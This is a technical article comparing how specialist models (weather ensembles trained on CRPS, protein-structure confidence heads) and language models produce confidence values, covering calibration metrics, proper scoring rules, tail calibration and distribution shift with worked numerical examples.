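# Confidence in specialist models and in language models: proper scoring rules, ensembles and conformal prediction compared with stated and sampled confidence

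## What a confidence value says and what it can promise

A confidence value is a numerical estimate of how likely a prediction is to be right. Forecasters, chemists, doctors and chatbot users all act on such numbers, and two kinds of machine-learning system now produce them. Specialist models make one kind of prediction and learn from data in that domain. A weather model, for example, learns from past weather, and a protein-structure model learns from known protein shapes. General language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn from text on almost every subject, and their developers then train them further on human judgements of which answers are better. Both kinds of model can attach "90%" to an answer, but they produce that figure in very different ways.

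*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a weather forecasting system from Google DeepMind. It consists of four neural networks, trained separately from different random starting points. Each network takes in the two latest states of the atmosphere plus 32 random numbers and computes the state six hours later; its output then becomes its next input, out to 15 days. Every network produces 14 forecasts, with fresh random numbers each time, which makes 56 in all. For the temperature in one town next Thursday afternoon, the range that holds the middle 50 of those forecasts is roughly a 90% interval. Training shaped the width of that range by trying to minimize a penalty called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which takes the average distance of two forecasts from the weather that followed and subtracts half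 the distance between the forecasts. Two forecasts that miss on the same side therefore receive a larger penalty than two that straddle the outcome. The team trained the final model on data up to the end of 2022 and then compared its spread with the weather of 2023.

A chatbot writes "I am 90% sure" the same way it writes the rest of its answer, by computing a probability for every possible next word fragment, picking one, and repeating. The probability of writing "90" rather than "80" is different from the stated 90%, and it has no fixed relation to the chance that the answer is right. The stated 90% may still be a good figure, depending on what training rewarded and what anyone measured afterwards.

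### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies: of all the answers to which it assigns 90%, 90% are right. For a classifier $f$ that turns an input $X$ into a list of probabilities $p$, one for each possible label $y$, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives the condition as

$$P(Y = y \mid f(X) = p) = p_y \quad \text{for every } p.$$

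Most measurements use a weaker version that applies only to the label with the highest probability. In both versions the left-hand side is a frequency over a population of cases, so the claim "this model is calibrated" is incomplete without a specified population.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, in the form that *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses. Sort $n$ predictions by confidence into $M$ bins of equal width. In each bin $B_m$, take the gap between the share of right answers (acc) and the average confidence (conf), then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of cases in it:

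$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

A model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence values don't help anyone decide which answers to check. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 70%. On questions where 70% of its answers are right, all the cases fall into one bin, the gap in that bin is zero, and the model is perfectly calibrated. On questions where 40% of its answers are right, the same model has an ECE of |0.40 − 0.70| = 0.30, although nothing inside it has changed.

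The constant model lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence value to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant model produces only ties, so it scores 0.5, which is chance. A model can also discriminate perfectly but be poorly calibrated. If it attaches 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but if half its answers are wrong, its ECE is nearly 0.5.

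In weather forecasting, the equivalent of the constant model is the climatological forecast. For Seattle on 4 July, it repeats the historical distribution of temperatures on that date. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that such forecasts are "calibrated by construction, but often lack sharpness", where sharpness means how concentrated the predicted distribution is. In their view, a forecaster should aim to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

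ECE can also miss errors that cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin holds equal numbers of answers at 65% confidence, of which 75% are right, and answers at 75% confidence, of which 65% are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the bin contributes nothing to ECE. Ensembles of numerical forecasts need a different check. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, require that a well-calibrated ensemble's standard deviation match, on average, the typical error of its mean, and that its event probabilities match observed frequencies. The ratio of spread to error should be close to 1, and a value below 1 points to overconfidence. Because this ratio is also an average, an ensemble that is too narrow over the tropics and too wide over Europe can pass the check.

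### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950 because he wanted a penalty that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The Brier score is $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of an event and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome.

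Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define the property that these rules share. Write $S(P, Q)$ for the average penalty of a forecaster who reports the distribution $P$ when outcomes really follow $Q$. The rule is proper if

$$S(Q, Q) \le S(P, Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and strictly proper if equality holds only when $P = Q$. Under a strictly proper rule, every report other than the true distribution costs more on average.

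If an event has a true probability of 0.7, a forecaster who reports 0.7 receives a Brier penalty of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 when it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 when it does not, so the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 instead raises the average to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, the average penalty for reporting $p$ when the true probability is $q$ is $q(1 - q) + (p - q)^2$. The first term comes from the event's unpredictability and the second from misreporting its probability. The logarithmic score penalizes extreme reports more heavily. For this event, a report of 1 has an average penalty of 0.3 under the Brier score but an infinite one under the logarithmic score, because the event sometimes fails to happen.

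Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty is the plain distance $|p - y|$ instead of its square, the honest report of 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.42 and a report of 1 receives only 0.30, so forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate.

Proper scores also reward discrimination, which ECE does not measure. Suppose the constant 70% model is right on 70% of the questions. A second model gives the same answers but assigns 90% confidence to half of them and 50% to the rest, and is right at those rates. Both models have an ECE of zero, but the second has a better Brier score, 0.17 compared with 0.21.

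The same property makes these rules useful for training, since a network can adjust its outputs to lower its average penalty over many examples. Ideally, training produces a model that outputs, for each input, the true distribution of outcomes given that input. Waghmare and Ziegel's review includes a proof that, under a strictly proper rule, only such a model achieves the lowest expected penalty, except that its outputs may differ on sets of inputs that have probability zero. Inputs of a kind that never occurs in the training population belong to such a set, so the model can output anything for them without raising its expected penalty.

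### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, as with a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, for example when there is too little training data. FGN represents aleatoric uncertainty with the 32 random numbers inside each network, and epistemic uncertainty with the disagreement between its four networks.

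What counts as aleatoric uncertainty depends on the model. Alet and colleagues define it as randomness that is irreducible "from the perspective of a model", because the atmospheric states that FGN receives leave out much of the real atmosphere. A model with finer observations could predict some of what FGN treats as chance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that noise that is irreducible for one model can be structured variation in a richer model.

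Researchers also disagree on how to measure the epistemic part. *Position* (2025), a critique of the two-way split, considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, which are both certain but contradict each other. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is measured by how much the models disagree, but close to zero if it is measured by how many models remain. Readers can therefore learn little from a number labelled "epistemic uncertainty" unless they know the formula used to calculate it.

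More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although textbooks describe it as the part that more data removes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows this with a small example that has two kinds of input, A and B. Every training case is of kind A, and its label is a fair coin flip. A hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, fixes the label of every input of kind B. The uncertainty about a B label is a full bit, and none of it is due to chance, since anybody who knew the hidden bit would know the label. A million more cases of kind A would leave that uncertainty unchanged, while a single case of kind B would remove it. Young also works out a noisier version in which a small share of the training data is of kind B. In that version, the data barely reduce the uncertainty until the expected number of B cases gets near one, so ten thousand records do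 little for a group that supplies one record in a hundred thousand.

### Ways in which the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The constant 70% model has already undergone one, which could have been a change in the mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose the model gets 80% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones. If 80% of the questions in the first collection are easy, its overall accuracy there is 70%. If only 20% are easy in the second, its accuracy drops to 40%.

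This is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome (here, whether the answer is right) stays the same. The shift makes the constant model miscalibrated. A model that gives the same answers but assigns 80% confidence to its answers on easy inputs and 30% on hard ones has an ECE of zero on both collections. Confidence stays calibrated under a new mix if it is right for each type of input, not just on average over the old mix.

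A different problem arises when the relation between input and outcome changes. Suppose the questions are about who holds which public office, and an election has just taken place. Accuracy on the easy questions falls from 80% to 50%. On the first collection, both models now have an ECE of 0.24, and the finer model has lost its advantage. Because the questions look the same as before, only new outcomes can reveal the change.

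A model may also receive inputs of a kind never seen in training, such as questions in a language that the training data did not contain. The relation between input and outcome may be stable there, so the formal definition of covariate shift can still apply, but the model has had no chance to learn that relation. This is Young's kind B. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, treat behaviour on such inputs as separate from calibration and test it separately. They reasonably want a network to report high uncertainty on data from a completely different dataset, but calibration on the original dataset does not imply that it will.

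### Theorem, incentive and measurement

People call a confidence value reliable on quite different grounds, and the word hides which one they have in mind.

A theorem sometimes supports a confidence value. Conformal prediction is a procedure that turns any model's scores into sets of possible answers, and a proof shows that, under one assumption, these sets contain the truth at a chosen rate. The assumption is that the new case and the cases used to set up the procedure are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If this is false, the proof no longer applies.

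Training with a strictly proper penalty pulls a network towards the true probabilities but doesn't guarantee that it reaches them. The pull has visible effects. Lang and colleagues report that earlier weather ensembles, which combined networks trained on squared error, tended to have too little spread. But the proof about the lowest expected penalty applies to a model that reaches the minimum, and a real network may not, because it has finite data, a limited form and an optimiser that can stop early. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a CRPS-trained ensemble of 51 forecasts in its operational service since July 2025. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, using this penalty "ensures an accurate and well-calibrated distribution", but "encourages" would be more accurate than "ensures". While developing FGN, Alet and colleagues found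 that one of their training runs produced unstable forecasts, even though it used the same kind of penalty as the others. They noticed the fault by examining its forecasts for 2022, and then retrained that network from a different random start.

Alet and colleagues checked FGN's confidence by measurement, which is the remaining ground for trusting it. On forecasts for 2023, the model's ratio of spread to error stayed close to 1 at all lead times for the variables they plotted. This is direct evidence that no theorem or incentive can replace, but it covers only one version of one model on one year of weather. They mention that the operational version of GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model, is slightly less well calibrated than the version its developers first published, which they had trained and tested on a different record of past weather.

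Surface calibration is calibration observed on tested data, with no theorem or mechanism that gives reason to expect it on other data. The constant 70% model is a clear example. FGN's calibration is more than surface calibration because its penalty acted on forecasts for many separate weather situations. This gives some reason to expect sensible spreads in similar situations next year, though much less in weather unlike anything on record. If a chatbot's "90% sure" answers are right nine times in ten on some set of questions, the score alone doesn't show whether its calibration is only surface calibration. On the first collection of questions above, the constant model and the model that separates easy from hard both have an ECE of exactly zero. Telling them apart requires examining how the confidence arises or testing again on a different mix, where the constant model's ECE rises to 0.30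 and the other model's stays at zero.

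## Output heads trained on proper scoring rules

The output head is the last part of a network and turns its internal numbers into a prediction. In many specialist models, the head outputs a full probability distribution, which training penalizes with a proper scoring rule. The form of the head limits which distributions the model can express, and the scoring rule determines which of them training favours. Some protein-structure models also have heads that predict the model's own error.

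### From an input to a distribution

A classifier usually ends in a softmax. For an input $x$, the network computes one score $z_k$ for each possible label $k$, and the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A softmax output head converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The training penalty, cross-entropy, is the logarithmic score $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability given to the label $y$ that occurred. The penalty is 0.41 if the top-scoring label is right and 2.41 if the bottom one is. Each training step raises the score of the label that occurred in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowers every other score in proportion to its probability. If similar inputs come with different labels, these changes cancel out only when each probability equals the share of cases with that label. Language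 models use the same head and penalty when they first learn to predict the next word fragment, so the argument applies to their fragment probabilities but not to a percentage they write in an answer.

For a numerical outcome, a head can output two numbers, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat these as describing a Gaussian bell curve and train the network on the logarithmic score of that curve:

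$$-\log p(y \mid x) = \frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \text{constant}.$$

The first term penalizes a large variance, and the second penalizes a small variance when the predicted mean is off. For a miss of 2 units, the penalty is 2.00 with a standard deviation of 1, 1.19 with a standard deviation of 2 and 1.51 with a standard deviation of 4. Over many similar inputs, the variance with the lowest average penalty is the average squared miss. Plain squared error, the more common penalty for numerical predictions, trains the network to predict the mean but not the spread.

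In *Efficient training sets for surrogate models of tokamak turbulence*, Zanisi, Ho and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of head in a fast substitute for simulations of the hot plasma in fusion reactors. A classifier trained on cross-entropy predicts whether turbulence will develop, and Gaussian heads predict how much heat and matter it will carry.

A Gaussian head can only produce a single hump. If an outcome is either 0 or 10 with equal probability, the best that such a head can do is a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, which puts the highest density on a value that never occurs. Ensemble generators such as FGN avoid this restriction by producing samples instead of a formula. Their usual penalty is the CRPS, which has two equivalent forms:

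$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(z) - \mathbb{1}[y \le z]\bigr)^2 dz = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|.$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$, the indicator $\mathbb{1}[y \le z]$ is 1 if that happens and 0 if it doesn't, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. In the integral, each threshold $z$ contributes a Brier score for the event "at most $z$", so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds. The other form needs only samples. Alet and colleagues draw two forecasts $x^1$ and $x^2$ in each training step and compute

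$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|x^1 - y| + |x^2 - y|\bigr) - \tfrac{1}{2}|x^1 - x^2|.$$

If the temperature is 20 °C, forecasts of 16 and 18 have a loss of 3 − 1 = 2, while forecasts of 18 and 22 have a loss of 2 − 2 = 0. The last term subtracts half the distance between the two samples. Treating the samples as the whole forecast distribution would subtract only a quarter of that distance, and training on that version would favour ensembles that are too narrow.

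FGN's total penalty averages this quantity over all locations, heights and weather variables. The CRPS is strictly proper for one quantity at a time, so its guarantee covers the temperatures in Leeds and York separately, but not the chance that both cities are hot on the same day. To get coherent weather maps, Alet and colleagues feed the same 32 random numbers into every layer, where they act in the same way at every point on the globe. This makes it hard for the network to vary its forecast in one place only. In their tests, FGN represented such joint patterns better than GenCast in most of the cases they examined, though the theory does not guarantee this.

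### What properness proves under covariate shift

A model that outputs the true distribution of outcomes for each input achieves the lowest expected penalty under a proper scoring rule. Writing out the expected penalty shows why, and also shows what happens when the mix of inputs changes. If $q(x)$ is the density of inputs in training and $q(y \mid x)$ is the true distribution of outcomes for input $x$, then the expected penalty is

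$$\int q(x) \left[ \int q(y \mid x)\, S\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x), y\bigr)\, dy \right] dx.$$

A model that can output any distribution for any input can minimize the bracket separately for each $x$. The density $q(x)$ affects only the weight of each bracket, not where its minimum lies. Under pure covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but $q(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Every bracket is then still at its minimum, so the ideal predictor is still optimal and calibrated, as long as the training density was above zero wherever the new inputs fall.

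An ideal predictor trained on a proper score can remain calibrated outside the training distribution. Many real models are calibrated only on that distribution, because they have to accept larger errors on some inputs to reduce errors on others. The constant 70% model does this for easy and hard questions. Its 70% is the best single figure for a collection in which four out of five questions are easy, but it is wrong for a harder mix.

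### Where trained networks fall short

The most familiar problem is that training minimizes the average penalty over a finite set of cases. If each input occurs only once, a classifier minimizes cross-entropy by giving 100% to the label that occurred with it. The incentive to overfit is even stronger for a Gaussian head, whose penalty falls without limit if the mean passes exactly through every training point and the variance shrinks to zero. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues set a minimum variance to keep the computation stable, but this doesn't make variances above the minimum correct. Large weather models can overfit too. Alet and colleagues halved the weight on one group of variables to curb overfitting as FGN grew.

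Even with unlimited data, a model trained on a proper score can be miscalibrated if its family is too limited to fit the true probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single input $x$ and two equally common labels. Cases with label 0 have $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1, and cases with label 1 have $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is 0 below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression, a simple model trained on cross-entropy, can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps. The best curve reaches about 81% at $x = 1$. Whenever the model gives a probability between 50% and 81%, label 1 occurs half the time, and whenever it gives more than 81%, label 1 always occurs. A flat line at 50% belongs to the same family and is perfectly calibrated,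 but training doesn't produce it because it doesn't separate the labels at all and so has a higher cross-entropy.

The same paper shows that, for any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its forecasts lowers its expected loss. A relabelling is a function $\kappa$ that changes every forecast of $v$ to $\kappa(v)$. If events forecast at 70% happen half the time, changing those forecasts to 50% lowers the loss, and the same kind of correction works for any miscalibrated model. If the forecasts already match the frequencies, properness ensures that no relabelling lowers the loss. This is encouraging because the condition is much weaker than reaching the lowest possible loss, which real optimizers rarely do.

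Networks cannot easily represent relabellings that jump about, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for smooth ones. They measure miscalibration by looking for a pattern in the errors $y - f(x)$ that a slowly varying function $\eta$ of the forecast can pick up:

$$\text{smCE}(f) = \sup_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\bigr],$$

where $\eta$ stays between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than the forecast itself. For squared loss, the square of this error is at most the amount by which smooth relabelling could reduce the loss. If relabelling could save no more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01.

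A few extra layers can represent a smooth relabelling, so Błasiok and colleagues suggest that a well-trained deep network has probably already reduced its loss in this easy way. This would explain why many recent networks are calibrated without correction. Their argument is a heuristic, and it depends on the loss on new cases rather than on the training set. Older image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly but were poorly calibrated on new images. Current networks train on so much data that their losses on the training set and on new cases are nearly the same.

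However, the theorem concerns one fixed distribution of cases, so the condition gives no protection against covariate shift. Even the constant 70% model satisfies the condition on the collection where it is calibrated, because relabelling can only replace 70% with a worse constant.

The penalty doesn't constrain the output outside the training range, so the output there depends on how the model extrapolates. In the example of the two labels, no training case lies beyond $x = 3$, yet the fitted logistic curve gives a probability above 99.999% at $x = 10$. Zanisi and colleagues note that the uncertainties of neural networks generally grow away from the training data, but that their calibration there remains a concern. This calibration matters for their method, which repeatedly selects the most uncertain plasma conditions for the next simulations and so shifts the training data away from the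 original mix.

### Calibration in the tails

Errors in the probabilities of rare events add little to the average penalty. Under the Brier score, the average penalty rises by the square of the error in a probability, so reporting 0.5% for an event with a probability of 1% adds only 0.000025, whereas reporting 45% for an event with a probability of 50% adds 0.0025. The first error halves the apparent risk but adds only a hundredth as much to the penalty as the second. The CRPS has the same weakness because it is a sum of Brier scores. Under the logarithmic score, the second error adds less than three times as much as the first.

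Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, studied the problem directly. They call a forecast tail calibrated at a threshold $t$ if it meets two requirements. Outcomes above $t$ must be as frequent as the forecasts imply,

$$P(Y > t) = \mathbb{E}[1 - F(t)],$$

and when the outcome does exceed $t$, its size must follow the part of the forecast distribution that lies above $t$. A forecast can be calibrated overall without meeting either requirement. If the model family contains the true distribution, a strictly proper score will find it given enough data, and both kinds of calibration follow. If it doesn't, the winner depends on the score. In a simulation, the team mixed a forecast that was calibrated overall with one that was calibrated only in the tail. The mixture with the best logarithmic score, 1.52 compared with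 1.53 and 1.58 for its ingredients, was calibrated in neither sense.

The team then forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 weather stations, using the UK Met Office's physics-based ensemble forecasts as input. They compared a simple linear model, a neural network that outputs the parameters of a bell-shaped curve, and a generative network that outputs samples, and trained all three on the CRPS. Overall, the forecasts were well calibrated or close to it. For winds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the strongest 2.5% of cases, they were often badly miscalibrated, and the more flexible models did not fix this.

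Imperfect optimization also affected calibration for strong winds. The team trained the bell-curve network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random elements of training. Some of the networks were fairly well calibrated for strong winds and others were severely miscalibrated, but all 100 had similar CRPS values and similar overall calibration, so selecting among them by CRPS would not have revealed the problem.

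Two changes to the penalty helped. One adds a threshold-weighted CRPS, which counts only thresholds above 12.5 metres per second, and the other adds a direct measure of tail miscalibration. The table gives the average change relative to training on the CRPS alone, and positive numbers are improvements.

| Model | Added penalty | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
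| Linear model | Threshold-weighted CRPS | +45% | −14% | −0.1% |
| Linear model | Tail miscalibration | +65% | −187% | −4.8% |
| Bell-curve network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | +49% | +10% | −0.1% |
| Bell-curve network | Tail miscalibration | +2% | −16% | −0.1% |
| Generative network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | +49% | +1% | −0.2% |
| Generative network | Tail miscalibration | +57% | −42% | −1.0% |

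The figure of −187% looks worse than it is, because the linear model's overall miscalibration was already small and the gain in the tail was larger in absolute terms. Still, the need for a trade-off indicates that these models had not found the true distribution. The true distribution has zero miscalibration by any measure, so adding such a measure to the penalty would not move the minimum. The threshold-weighted CRPS looks like the better remedy here, with consistent gains in the tail and almost no loss of accuracy.

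### Record-breaking heat in 2022

Record heat is a harder test, and a CRPS-trained model did well on it. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of air temperature two metres above the ground for all land areas in 2022, at lead times from 12 to 120 hours. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded every value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell, month and hour of the day. The forecasts came from WeatherNext2 (the operational version of FGN), WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. GenCast is a diffusion model, which produces each forecast by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, and its training doesn't use the CRPS. The team also included a statistically corrected version of the physics ensemble, because weather services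 rarely issue the raw one.

Adding up a model's forecast probabilities gives the number of records it implies. At a lead time of 72 hours, the ratio of observed to implied records was about 0.97 for WeatherNext2. For the raw physics ensemble it was 1.48, meaning 148 records occurred for every 100 implied. The corrected ensemble implied too many records, with a ratio of 0.72. WeatherNext2 also had the best Brier score for records, improving on the raw physics ensemble by 24%, compared with 21% for WeatherGen and 14% for the corrected ensemble.

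Depending on the lead time, between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the raw physics ensemble, but only 9–17% were hotter than every member of WeatherNext2. The physics ensemble as a whole was too cool for London on 19 July 2022, even 12 hours ahead. The share of records an ensemble missed is weaker evidence of calibration than the ratio of observed to implied records. WeatherNext2 had a slight advantage because it had 64 members and the physics ensemble had 50. Any calibrated ensemble will also miss a higher share of records than of ordinary temperatures, because record days are partly days that turned out hotter than expected. In addition, the corrected ensemble missed only 9–16% of records although it predicted far too many of them.

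Zhang and colleagues (2026) had reached the opposite conclusion. According to Wessel and colleagues, they found that AI models underestimate how often heat records occur and how hot they get, compared with physics-based models. Wessel and colleagues reply that the study looked mainly at deterministic models, which output one value per place and time. Training on squared error pushes such a model towards the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of 40 °C and a 70% chance of 34 °C, the best forecast under squared error is 35.8 °C, so the model never predicts the record. The benchmark, HRES, is a single high-resolution physics forecast. It simulates one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes reach 40 °C.

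The physics models provide good evidence for this reply. On record days, HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's own physics ensemble in more than 80% of cases and had much smaller errors. This doesn't mean the ensemble's physics is worse at extremes, since both forecasts come from the same model. Looking only at days when a record occurred also favours models that predict records too often, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

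In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) reached the same answer by a different method. They used one statistical method to convert the single-value forecasts of three AI models and the physics-based HRES into distributions, then scored these with the threshold-weighted CRPS on all cases in 2020, including those without an extreme. In most settings, the AI models' forecasts, especially those of GraphCast and FuXi, contained the most information about extremes, and the ranking hardly changed for record-breaking events. Because the team fitted the conversion to the same cases it scored, this result concerns the information in the forecasts, not the calibration of any confidence the models themselves produce.

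Running a deterministic model many times is not enough to make it a good probabilistic one. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) made 50-member ensembles from three deterministic models by slightly disturbing the starting weather. These ensembles narrowed the gap to the physics ensemble and to a CRPS-trained ensemble from ECMWF but did not close it, and the choice of disturbance mattered less than the choice of model. On balance, Zhang and colleagues identified a real limit of single-value forecasts, but it doesn't apply to models trained to output distributions.

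It is less clear how far the 2022 result supports confidence under distribution shift. The baseline for records ended in 2017, but the training data continued past that year. According to Alet and colleagues, the archived GenCast forecasts for each year come from a version fine-tuned on data from 2016 up to the start of that year, so the model may have trained on some temperatures above the old records. A network that shares its parameters across the globe has also trained on temperatures in Spain that would be records in London. Alet and colleagues also used 2022 to tune FGN's design and trained their final version on it, so the result for WeatherNext2 is a clean test only if the archived forecasts came from an earlier version. This is a smaller worry because WeatherGen's ratio for heat extremes was almost as good, at 0.94–0.96.

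The choice of reference data had a large effect. Wessel and colleagues took their reference temperatures from ECMWF's operational estimates of the state of the atmosphere, on which both AI models had trained. ERA5, an older reconstruction of past weather on a coarser grid, contains 622,799 records for 2022 and the operational data 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. When they used ERA5 instead, both AI ensembles were strongly overconfident, with ratios of spread to error close to that of the physics ensemble, and lost most of their advantage at high thresholds. At 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext2 again beat the physics ensemble, by 10% in Brier score at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. But about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble.

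Switching the reference data changes the outcomes but not the inputs, so the argument about covariate shift does not apply. WeatherNext2's excellent ratio of 0.97 measures calibration against one estimate of the truth. The station data suggest that its advantage over the physics ensemble is real, but they do not show equally good calibration. The study also covers only one year and one variable, temperature, which is easy in that it changes smoothly in space and time. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out problems with extrapolation beyond the training data.

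### Heavy rain and radar echoes

The same training method has been less successful for rain, which is patchier than temperature. *Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes HRRRCast, a diffusion model from the US weather agency NOAA that forecasts for the contiguous United States on a 3-kilometre grid. Its ensembles are too narrow for many variables. For comparison, the team trained a separate model on the CRPS, following FGN's design with 32 random numbers and two forecasts per training step. This model's ratio of spread to error was closer to 1 for most variables, as expected from the theory. For precipitation and radar reflectivity, a measure of storm intensity, its ensembles were still too narrow.

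Physics-based ensembles also have trouble with rain. Over two and a half months, Carpenter and colleagues compared HRRRCast with HREF, an operational ensemble that combines several physics models. For three-hour rain totals, HRRRCast had too little spread and HREF too much. HREF's probabilities were more reliable for light and moderate rain. For totals above 25 millimetres, such rain followed HREF's highest probabilities only about 16% of the time, compared with about 39% for HRRRCast.

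More than 90% of HRRRCast's training samples contain little or no rain or storm activity, so heavy storms have little influence on an unweighted loss. Carpenter and colleagues therefore multiplied the squared errors for rain and reflectivity by up to three when the actual values were extreme. This improved forecasts of strong storms, but weighting a penalty by the outcome makes a proper score improper. If an event with a 10% probability counts three times as much when it happens, the expected logarithmic score is lowest for a forecast of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9) = 25%. The team kept the limit at three partly because a limit of five moved the distribution of forecast reflectivity further from the reference. The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids the distortion because its weights depend on thresholds fixed in advance rather than on the observed weather.

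## Confidence heads in protein structure models

A protein structure model outputs a position for every atom, but these positions have no built-in probability. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3, both from Google DeepMind, and several models with a similar design therefore have a confidence head, which estimates how close the main network's predicted structure is to the real one.

### How pLDDT and ipTM are computed

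The best-known confidence value is pLDDT, a prediction of an accuracy score called the local distance difference test (LDDT). An atom's LDDT is based on its distances to all neighbours within 15 ångströms (Å) in the experimentally determined structure (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom). The score is the average of four percentages, which are the shares of those distances that the predicted structure reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. For example, if the shares are 40%, 60%, 90% and 100%, the atom's LDDT is 72.5.

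Computing the real LDDT requires a known structure, which is available for training examples but not for a new protein. During training, the developers divide the scale from 0 to 100 into 50 bins and train the head with cross-entropy to give a high probability to the bin that contains the real LDDT. For a new protein, pLDDT is the average of the bin centers, weighted by the head's probabilities. A head that gives 60% to the bin centered at 91 and 40% to the bin centered at 51 reports a pLDDT of 75, the same as a head that gives nearly all its probability to the bin centered at 75.

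A structure can be accurate locally but have its parts in the wrong places relative to each other. A second output therefore predicts, for each pair of parts $i$ and $j$, how far $j$ is from its true position when the predicted and real structures are lined up on $i$. The training again uses bins and cross-entropy. The predicted TM-score, or pTM, condenses these errors $e_{ij}$ into one number for a structure with $N$ parts:

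$$\text{pTM} = \max_i \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1 + (e_{ij}/d_0)^2}\right].$$

The length $d_0$ grows with the size of the structure and is about 5.3 Å for a protein of 200 amino acids. In a protein of that size, a part 5.3 Å out of place contributes 0.5 to the average, and one 16 Å out contributes about 0.1. The interface version, ipTM, uses only pairs in different molecules, so it measures confidence in how the molecules fit together. ipTM runs from 0 to 1, but a value of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the prediction is right.

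Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so training moves the head's predicted probabilities towards the true frequency of each level of accuracy in the training population. But the head predicts the model's error largely from the same internal representation that produced the structure. If the network represents an unfamiliar molecule as though it were a familiar one, that mistake can make the structure wrong and the confidence value high. The head also learns mostly from structures used to train the main network, where errors tend to be smaller than on new molecules.

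### Disordered regions

Confidence heads work well for intrinsically disordered regions, which are stretches of protein with no stable shape. AlphaFold 3 generates structures by diffusion and sometimes produces a compact fold where the real protein has none. Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, reports that the model's developers added training structures from an earlier model that represents disordered regions as loose loops, which greatly reduced the false folds but did not eliminate them. Users can rely on low pLDDT scores to spot the remaining ones, since low scores did mark disordered regions when the developers tested them on proteins outside the training data.

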